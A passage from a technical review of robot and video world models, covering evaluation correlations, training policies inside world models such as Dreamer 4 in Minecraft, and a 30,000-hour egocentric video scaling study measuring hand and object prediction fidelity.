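| World model | UR5e arm | DROID-style arm | Two-armed ALOHA-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamDojo | 0.45 → 0.69 | 0.47 → 0.79 | 0.33 → 0.49 |
| Cosmos 3 | 0.09 → 0.33 | 0.43 → 0.58 | 0.30 → 0.69 |

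Each correlation is calculated from eight points, one for each combination of four checkpoints and two tasks, with 12 episodes per point. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.79 runs from about 0.2 to 0.96, so the individual values are unreliable. The rise in all six cases is more convincing. The reported results don't include how many failures the models turned into successes, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from removing that error.

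Video quality usually improved as well, but it would have been a poor way to choose the best simulator. On ALOHA-2, DreamDojo with the new loss had an FVD of 188 and a correlation of 0.49, while Cosmos 3 had a worse FVD of 257 but a higher correlation of 0.69.

The new loss also helped with choosing actions. Five checkpoints of a policy each proposed a movement, the world model predicted the result of each, and a separate network picked the most promising movement. On simulated pick-and-place tasks, choosing among the proposals at random succeeded in 46.7% of attempts, compared with 60.0% using DreamDojo's predictions and 68.3% using those of the version with the new loss.

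### Practising in Minecraft

Training a policy inside the model is riskier than testing one, because reinforcement learning reinforces any behaviour that scores well in the model, even when the score results from the model's errors. The best-known case in gameplay is Minecraft, where obtaining a diamond can take more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that the agent Dreamer obtained one by playing the game for up to 100 million steps. A later version, Dreamer 4, described in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025), was the first agent to obtain diamonds without playing the game during training. It learned from a fixed set of recordings and practised only inside its own two-billion-parameter world model.

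Hafner and colleagues first trained the world model on video and actions, then trained it further to clone the recorded players' actions and to predict rewards. Only then did reinforcement learning begin, with several restrictions that make the model's errors harder to exploit. Every practice rollout starts from a recorded scene. The large network stays frozen, so practice changes only the small parts that choose actions and estimate future reward. A penalty,

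0.3 × KL(π ‖ π_clone)

grows as the policy π moves away from the cloned one. And each update considers only whether an action turned out better or worse than expected, not by how much, so an absurdly high imagined reward counts no more than a modest one.

The design also keeps task information out of the part of the network that predicts video. If that part received the task as an input, it might predict diamonds just because the agent was looking for them.

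Keeping a policy close to what the recorded players did makes it hard for the policy to discover a strategy that none of them used, even where the model would have predicted that strategy's results correctly.

Dreamer 4 outperformed behaviour cloning, and it also outperformed VPT, OpenAI's earlier agent trained on recordings, while using a hundredth of the data. Its world model needed action labels for only a small part of its video. These results are good evidence for training agents inside a world model. The comparisons didn't vary the model's size, so they don't show whether a larger model with a lower loss would have trained a better agent.

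### Practising for a real robot

Zhou and colleagues used a world model to improve a policy for a two-armed robot. They started with one policy trained on 100 demonstrations for each of six tasks, from pressing a button to folding a towel. The policy then made 120 real attempts at each task, so the world model's training data included both successes and the policy's typical failures. All further training of the policy took place inside the world model. In 20 real trials per task, the average success rate rose from 39.2% to 55.8% (from 47 to 67 successes in 120 trials), with improvement on every task.

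Long tasks were harder to simulate accurately. Packing a phone into a box takes four stages and about 700 steps, and rollouts from the beginning increasingly overestimated how often the policy completed the later stages. The group therefore started training rollouts from recorded frames at the beginning of each stage and rewarded only the completion of that stage. In testing, the policy still had to complete the whole task from start to finish.

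| Training for phone packing | Real success in 20 trials |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 30% |
| Practice from the beginning, one final reward | 50% |
| Practice from the beginning, a reward per stage | 55% |
| Practice by stage, in proportion to how often the policy reached each | 20% |
| Practice by stage, equal shares | 75% |

Short rollouts alone were evidently not enough. The policy completed the last stage in only 4 of the 18 trials that reached it when shares were proportional, compared with 15 of 16 when they were equal.

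Zhou and colleagues also smoothed the random changes the policy makes to its actions to explore. Changing each action independently makes the arm jitter. The model predicts this jitter badly, and its training data contains little of it. They instead shifted all the actions in a short sequence by the same random amount. In a simulated bottle task, this gave 91.8% success from random starting positions, compared with 74.2% for independent changes.

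WoVR+ does not compare model sizes, but it unusually trains the same policy with the same rewards in three world models of different accuracy. The table gives each model's prediction error for the head camera on held-out recordings, and the policy's success on two simulated tasks from random starting positions.

| Where the policy practised | LPIPS | Adjust a bottle | Click a bell |
|---|---|---|---|
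| Nowhere | – | 70.7% | 72.7% |
| Ctrl-World | 0.318 | 76.6% | 78.5% |
| WoVR, the earlier version | 0.231 | 83.2% | 90.6% |
| WoVR+ | 0.148 | 91.8% | 93.8% |
| The benchmark's own simulator, until progress stopped | – | 94.5% | 98.8% |

Better prediction was associated with better control on both tasks. The comparison covers only three models, which also differ in design, so it can't establish a law, but it is more direct evidence than most studies provide.

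In PlayWorld, Yin and colleagues took policies trained on fewer than ten demonstrations and improved them by reinforcement learning inside two world models. The model trained on robot play raised real-world success by up to 65%. The model trained on human demonstrations gave smaller gains, and training became unstable as the policy exploited failures that the model did not predict, which lowered the policy's real-world success.

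### Image quality, controllability and more data

*World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compares many world models to find which properties predict success. In its benchmark, a base policy proposes several plans, the world model predicts what the agent would see under each, and another component picks one to carry out. The most detailed results come from 551 episodes in which an agent moves around a building to identify a partly hidden object. Without a world model, a vision-language policy succeeded in 50.3% of them.

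Models that followed the commanded movements more closely tended to score higher, while attractive images didn't guarantee success. Zhang and colleagues conclude that controllability matters more than visual quality, and *GigaWorld-1* reaches a similar conclusion for testing robot policies.

The benchmark's visual quality score predicts how much people would like the image, while its controllability score is 1 − LPIPS between the predicted view and the true one, which is a measure of prediction error. The finding therefore supports judging a world model by its error on the actions it will be given rather than by how good its images look.

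Training the video generators further on recordings with actions usually helped. Zhang and colleagues varied the amount from 400 to 80,000 examples. Success rose from 60.3% to 63.3% with Wan 2.1, which has 14 billion parameters, and from 56.8% to 61.0% with the 1.5-billion-parameter Stable Video Diffusion (SVD). The smaller model gained about 4 points and the larger about 3, although the paper says the larger one benefited more. Each gain amounts to about 20 episodes, so the difference between them is weak evidence that either model benefits more.

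They also conclude that such data helps more than a better video generator. This holds for the open models they compared, but Runway's Gen-4 scored 64.8% without extra training, higher than any of the models they trained further.

Simulating more futures per episode had a larger effect than either. When the agent simulated 11 futures instead of three, success with SVD rose from 53.4% to 61.0%, almost twice the gain from 200 times as much training data.

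Results were weaker when the agent had to handle objects. The best world model raised a vision-language policy's success rate from 44.5% to 46.5%, or four more successful episodes out of 200. A weaker policy improved far more, from 24.0% to 44.7%, but that was only about the same as the vision-language policy's success rate without a world model.

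## Measuring what more data leaves unlearned

In *World-in-World*, simulated futures helped an agent look around a building more than they helped one handle objects. A success rate can't show whether the world model predicted the objects badly or another component failed. Dong, Bagchi and colleagues (2026), in *What 30,000 Hours of Ego-centric Video Does Not Teach*, therefore scored the predictions directly. They trained versions of NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 on up to 30,000 hours of first-person video, then measured separately how accurately each version predicted the person's hands and the objects being moved. Accuracy improved for both with more footage, but it remained much lower for the objects.

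### Three models and five amounts of footage

The three versions, called Edge, Nano and Super, have 4, 16 and 64 billion parameters. Half of each version's parameters belong to the network that generates the video. A model receives one camera frame, a description of the activity and the person's movements, and predicts the next 16 frames, which cover 1.6 seconds. The movements are given as 159 numbers per frame, covering the poses of the camera and wrists and the positions of the finger joints, elbows and shoulders.

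The training footage shows 14,019 people doing everyday manual work in homes, bakeries, farms, repair shops and over a hundred other kinds of place. The group put the clips in a fixed order that kept the mix of places roughly constant, trained each model through them once, and saved checkpoints at 300, 1,000, 3,000, 10,000 and 30,000 hours. Each smaller dataset is therefore part of the next larger one. These hours measure how much of the collection each checkpoint covers, but the model processes less video than that. A full run used 33.5 million windows of 17 frames, or about 15,800 hours.

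The group tested on 150 clips from a separate recording campaign with different cameras, people and sites. A quarter of that campaign's clips show kinds of environment that the training footage lacks. The group chose clips with active handling, accurate body positions and objects large enough to outline reliably.

### Measuring overlap

The metric comes from Bagchi, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Walk through Paintings*, who call it the Structural Consistency Score (SCS). Software outlines an object in the first frame and follows it through both the real and the predicted video. The score is the average overlap of the two outlines:

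SCS = (1/NT) Σ |P ∩ R| / |P ∪ R|

P is the set of pixels that the object covers in a predicted frame, R is the set it covers in the real frame, and the sum runs over N objects and T frames. If a square cup 40 pixels wide appears 10 pixels too far to the right, the two sets share 30 columns and together cover 50, so the score is 0.6.

The SCS formula doesn't include sharpness or texture, so SCS can rank models differently from the usual image measures. In Bagchi and colleagues' navigation tests, a model built on Cosmos had a better LPIPS after 16 frames than one built on Stable Video Diffusion (0.33 against 0.39), but a worse SCS (0.475 against 0.552).

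Dong and colleagues compute one score for the hands, which they call agent fidelity, and another for the handled objects. Even a perfect prediction would score below 1 because the tracking software makes mistakes. When the group restarted the tracker from different frames of the same real video, its outlines agreed with one another at 0.93 for the hands and 0.90 for the objects. These are the highest scores a model could realistically reach.

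The two scores measure rather different abilities, because the model receives the hands' movements as input and only has to draw them in the right place, but it has to predict what the object does. A 10-pixel error also lowers overlap more for small things, by 0.4 for the 40-pixel cup but only 0.15 for a shape 120 pixels wide. Some of the gap between the scores could therefore come from the difference in size between hands and objects.

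### Hands level off early, objects level off low

Between 300 and 3,000 hours, Nano's agent fidelity rose by 0.12, and over the next tenfold increase it rose by 0.06. The group fitted a curve that levels off,

S(D) = S∞ − c/D^α

where D is the number of hours and S∞ the score that the curve approaches. For the agent, S∞ was 0.811. Object fidelity rose by 0.14 over the whole range with Nano and by 0.10 with Edge, and showed no similar slowdown, so the group couldn't estimate a limit for it.

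A network given only a list of joint positions has to learn from footage which pixels a finger will cover. The group then calculated this with ordinary camera geometry and gave the network a coloured stick figure of the hands and arms, aligned with the image. With this skeleton, 1,000 hours of training footage gave higher agent fidelity than 30,000 hours without it, and 300 hours did as well as roughly 15,000. The fitted limit hardly changed, at 0.800. A team that needs accurate hands and already has calibrated body poses can therefore use far less footage by drawing those poses as skeletons.

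The skeleton also helped with objects, especially when footage was scarce. With it, Nano's object fidelity was about 0.44 with 300 hours of footage, 0.49 with 3,000 and 0.527 with 30,000, and the fitted curve levelled off at 0.565. The limits are 86% of the highest attainable score for the agent and 63% for objects.

Hiding the skeleton in a quarter of the training clips did not improve object fidelity, which at 10,000 hours was 0.509 with this change and 0.513 without it. The change was meant to address a concern that the skeleton might make the task too easy, so that the network learned less about how hands affect objects.

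Super, which the group trained only with the skeleton, had almost the same agent fidelity as Nano, but its fitted limit for objects was 0.034 higher. At that rate, object fidelity would match agent fidelity after about six more quadruplings of model size, or some 4,000 times the parameters. This estimate extrapolates very far from two model sizes. Edge can't serve as a third point because its video network started from scratch, while those of Nano and Super started from pretrained vision-language models.

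The errors behind these scores are often easy to see. In one prediction, the hand rises but the spoon it should be lifting stays on the table. In others, a rigid board stretches, a cucumber vanishes after a hand passes over it, and a sheet of paper stays folded while the hands move as if to unfold it.

### More noise where things move

LeCun's objection to pixel losses would explain this pattern, since objects in the hand cover little of the picture. Dong and colleagues tried to correct for this by changing how the network trains. Software tracked 256 points in three dimensions, which separates an object's own motion from the camera's. It then assigned a value M, between 0 and 1, that was high for regions moving near the hands.

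Cosmos 3 learns by removing noise from future frames, as DreamDojo does. In the selected regions, the group raised the noise level from s to s + δ, where

δ = 0.65 × M × min(s, 1 − s)

At s = 0.5 and M = 1, the noise level becomes 0.825. A half-noisy picture of a cup still shows roughly where the cup is, so the network can remove the noise without inferring how the push moved the cup. With more noise, the network has to rely on the first frame and the hand's movement. The network still receives 0.5 as its noise level, and the group adjusts the training target so that the target leads back to the same clean frame.

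The table compares this with other changes to Nano's training, all with the skeleton and 10,000 hours of footage.

| Training method | Agent fidelity | Object fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 0.779 | 0.513 |
| PhysisForcing, an earlier method for physical interactions | 0.780 | 0.515 |
| More weight on moving regions | 0.781 | 0.516 |
| More noise in random regions | 0.781 | 0.517 |
| More noise in moving regions | 0.786 | 0.526 |
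| More noise and more weight in moving regions | 0.788 | 0.532 |

Scores for objects varied by 0.003 to 0.005 between random seeds, so only the last two rows show a clear improvement. The comparison with random regions rules out the extra noise as the cause. Giving moving regions more weight did little, perhaps because the network could still predict them by removing noise from its input.

With 30,000 hours of footage, the combined method raised object fidelity from 0.527 to 0.546. That gain of 0.019 is about what the fitted curve predicts from ten times more footage. The gain was also 0.019 with 10,000 hours, so the method raises the curve without making it steeper.

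### Transfer to a humanoid

To test whether these gains carry over to robots, the group fine-tuned three versions of Nano on demonstrations of 11 simulated tasks for a two-armed humanoid. One began from NVIDIA's released weights, one from the 30,000-hour checkpoint trained in the ordinary way, and one from the checkpoint trained with the skeleton and the new noise schedule. The third version kept the skeleton and the new schedule during fine-tuning. The tests used actions from a robot policy instead of from demonstrations.

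| Starting point | Hand fidelity | Object fidelity | Agreement on success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released Cosmos 3 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 67% |
| Plus 30,000 hours of human video | 0.70 | 0.73 | 71% |
| Plus human video, skeleton and noise schedule | 0.88 | 0.79 | 81% |

Human video helped, but the changes to training helped more. The full method improved object fidelity over the released model on all 11 tasks, while ordinary training on human video lowered it on four. The large gain for hands is less impressive because the skeleton shows the model where the robot's hands are. Even the released model had higher object fidelity in the simulator than on human video, which the group attributes to the simulator's large, rigid objects. But object fidelity fell from 0.82 to 0.71 over the 16 predicted frames, while hand fidelity fell from 0.89 to 0.85.

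The last column is weak evidence because it rests on only 42 clips, 36 of which were successes in the simulator. For each clip, a reviewer watched the decisive moment of an attempt in the simulator and in the model's prediction, and recorded whether the two led to the same verdict of success or failure. A model that always showed success would have agreed with the simulator in 86% of clips, more than any of the three versions did. The released model agreed with the simulator on three of the six failures, and the other two versions each agreed on four.

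### How firm is the limit on objects?

The curve for objects shows the combined effect of more data and more compute. Each amount of footage corresponds to a checkpoint from the same run, so the 30,000-hour model had 100 times as many training steps as the 300-hour one. The experiment can't show how much the extra footage would have helped at a fixed number of steps, or whether a second pass through the same footage would have helped further.

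Dong and colleagues argue that their limits are, if anything, too high, because the models trained on less footage have more left to learn from it. Longer training would therefore raise the left end of the curve more than the right and flatten it. That is plausible, but longer training would also raise the right end by an unknown amount.

The 30,000-hour study also kept its learning rate constant, which can hide part of what a model has learned. In *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained six video models to predict a lamp swinging under an earthquake. Lowering the learning rate over the last 4,000 steps cut the error of four of them by 46% to 56%. The 30,000-hour study would probably gain less, because it used averaged weights for its tests, which has a similar smoothing effect. Still, the experiment would take little compute and is worth running before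 accepting 0.565 as a limit.

The estimated limit is also sensitive to small errors in the scores. A curve of the same form drawn exactly through the scores at 300, 3,000 and 30,000 hours levels off at 0.585. Moving the middle score up or down by as little as 0.004, a typical difference between seeds, puts the limit anywhere from 0.56 to 0.64. All of these limits are far below the agent's 0.80, and all imply that the next tenfold increase in footage would raise the score by 0.03 or less.

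The curve without the skeleton is harder to reconcile with the group's interpretation. By a rough calculation, it stood at about 0.51 at 30,000 hours and had been rising by 0.07 with each tenfold increase in data. Another tenfold increase at that rate would take it past the supposed limit of 0.565. Its rise will probably slow before then, as the agent's curve did, but the measurements don't yet show that.

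The metric also compares each prediction with a single recording, even when other outcomes were possible. If a push is equally likely to tip a cup or slide it, and a prediction scores 0.9 when it matches the recorded outcome and 0.2 when it doesn't, a perfect model that generated one future per test would average 0.55. That is close to the limit reported for objects. The attainable maximum of 0.90 allows for tracking errors but not for actions with several possible outcomes. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that mass, friction and stiffness are often impossible to judge from one frame, and that the hand hides the point of contact.

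Uncertainty about the future can't explain the whole gap, though. Some predictions were physically impossible, such as a cucumber vanishing or a board stretching, and both the larger model and the new noise schedule raised the score on the same clips.

Scoring against one outcome can even favour the worse model. If the cup slides 70% of the time, a model that always shows it sliding matches the recording in 70% of tests, while one that shows both outcomes in the right proportions matches in only 58%. In *CaliBench*, Sadeghi, Seidenschwarz and colleagues (2026) test the proportions directly, using events with known odds, such as dice, roulette and balls falling through rows of pegs. They generated 32 videos of each of nine scenes with six models, including Cosmos3-Super. Most combinations of model and scene departed significantly from the true odds, usually by showing a few outcomes too often.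 Veo 3.1 produced the same result on every throw of the die. A team that wants its planner to avoid risky pushes would need a test of this kind as well as an overlap score.

### Earlier tests of physical laws

Doubts about whether scaling teaches video models physics go back at least to *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (2024). Kang, Yue and colleagues trained video generators from scratch on a two-dimensional simulator in which balls rolled, collided or fell. The models received the first three frames and no actions, since those frames determine everything that follows. The researchers varied the training set from 30,000 to 3 million videos and the model from 22 million to 310 million parameters, then compared the balls' speeds in the generated videos with the correct speeds.

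Scaling worked almost perfectly when speeds and sizes were within the training range. For a ball rolling at constant speed, the largest model's error fell to 0.012, close to the 0.010 error from measuring speeds in the correct videos. Outside the training range, the same model's error was 0.427. Neither more data nor larger models reliably reduced that error, and a 456-million-parameter model did no better.

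The mistakes suggest that the models were copying the nearest training example. After training on fast balls moving in both directions, a model sometimes made a slow ball reverse. After training on red balls and blue squares, it turned a blue ball into a square.

Models did much better on new combinations of familiar objects. Kang and colleagues built each scene from four of eight kinds of object and had people judge whether the generated videos looked physically possible. When the models generated videos of unseen combinations, 67% looked wrong after training on 6 combinations, 18% after training on 30, and 10% after training on 60. All these models trained for the same number of steps, so more compute doesn't explain the improvement, although the number of training videos grew along with the number of combinations. When a smaller model was trained on all 60 combinations, 24% of its videos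 looked wrong.

Later work has weakened the claim that video models can only imitate their nearest examples. Li and colleagues trained models on videos of swinging lamps with effective lengths of 0.81 to 1.51 metres, then tested them on lengths of 0.70 and 1.76 metres. They calculated the length implied by the period of each generated swing. For the video generator Wan, the median error in this length was at most 6.3%, while copying the nearest training lamp would have given an error of at least 14%. In five of the six models, wide swings also correctly took longer than narrow ones, an effect that accounts for under 1% of the motion in the training videos.

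Pretraining may explain much of the difference, because all six models had already learned from large video collections. Two smaller networks without this pretraining predicted ordinary test cases more accurately than Wan, but they often failed on unfamiliar lengths and lost the object's shape when it started from a steep angle.

The amount of video the models started from also mattered. Given a single frame of a lamp held at 60 degrees, two of the six models never made it swing, but all six kept it swinging when given two seconds of motion. The models in the 30,000-hour study also start from one frame, so some of their errors may occur because a single frame doesn't show an object's speed.

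Brief contacts remained hard to predict even with more history. When Li and colleagues added a block that rocks and hits the floor, the model predicted only 31% of the rotation speed the block actually lost on impact. Grasping and pushing depend on contacts like this. *Apple-π* (2026) similarly finds that video models do worse when one physical event has to lead to another, and worse on real footage than on simulated scenes.

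The models also appear to hold information that they don't use. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports that plausible and implausible motion can be told apart from a video generator's internal activity, even when the generator's own videos break the same physical laws. *What about gravity in video generation?* (2025) reports that further training that rewarded Newtonian motion improved results on drops, throws and slopes beyond the training range. Both findings are consistent with the noise schedule result, where a different training signal produced an improvement that more footage had been slow to produce.

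### The reply from task success

Supporters of scaling can answer that robots keep improving over the same range of data. In *EgoScale*, Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours of human video with estimated hand movements. After the policy was trained further on demonstrations, its average task completion on a real robot with 22-jointed hands rose with each increase in video hours. Its action error on human video fell almost linearly with the logarithm of the hours (R² = 0.998). DYNA-2 and Open-HumanWAM extend the same upward trend in task success to far larger collections.

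In *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) also kept the number of training steps fixed, which the 30,000-hour study did not. They trained a world-action model with no human video and then with a quarter, half, three quarters and all of a 7,831-hour collection. Real-robot success on four tasks rose with each increase in video, from 50% to 65% overall. Chance could just about explain the 12 additional successes in 80 attempts, but the average share of each task completed also rose, from 69.4% to 87.5%.

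Most of this gain came from examples of how people move. Adding the footage without any action labels raised the number of successes from 40 to 42. Adding arm movements raised it to 45, and adding finger movements raised it to 52. Human movement was also the easiest part to learn in the 30,000-hour study.

Rising task success doesn't show that the object predictions have become accurate. The policy in *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* generates no video when it controls the robot, and it uses new camera frames to track where objects have actually gone. Slow progress on predicting objects doesn't rule out large gains in control either, since RoboJEPA began to push objects correctly only above a certain amount of compute. Dong and colleagues say the objects in their videos are far from accurate enough for simulation, but the overlap score that a useful simulator needs is still unknown. A team could estimate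 it by running the same policies on a robot and in several checkpoints of the world model, then finding the score at which the simulated results begin to match the real ones.
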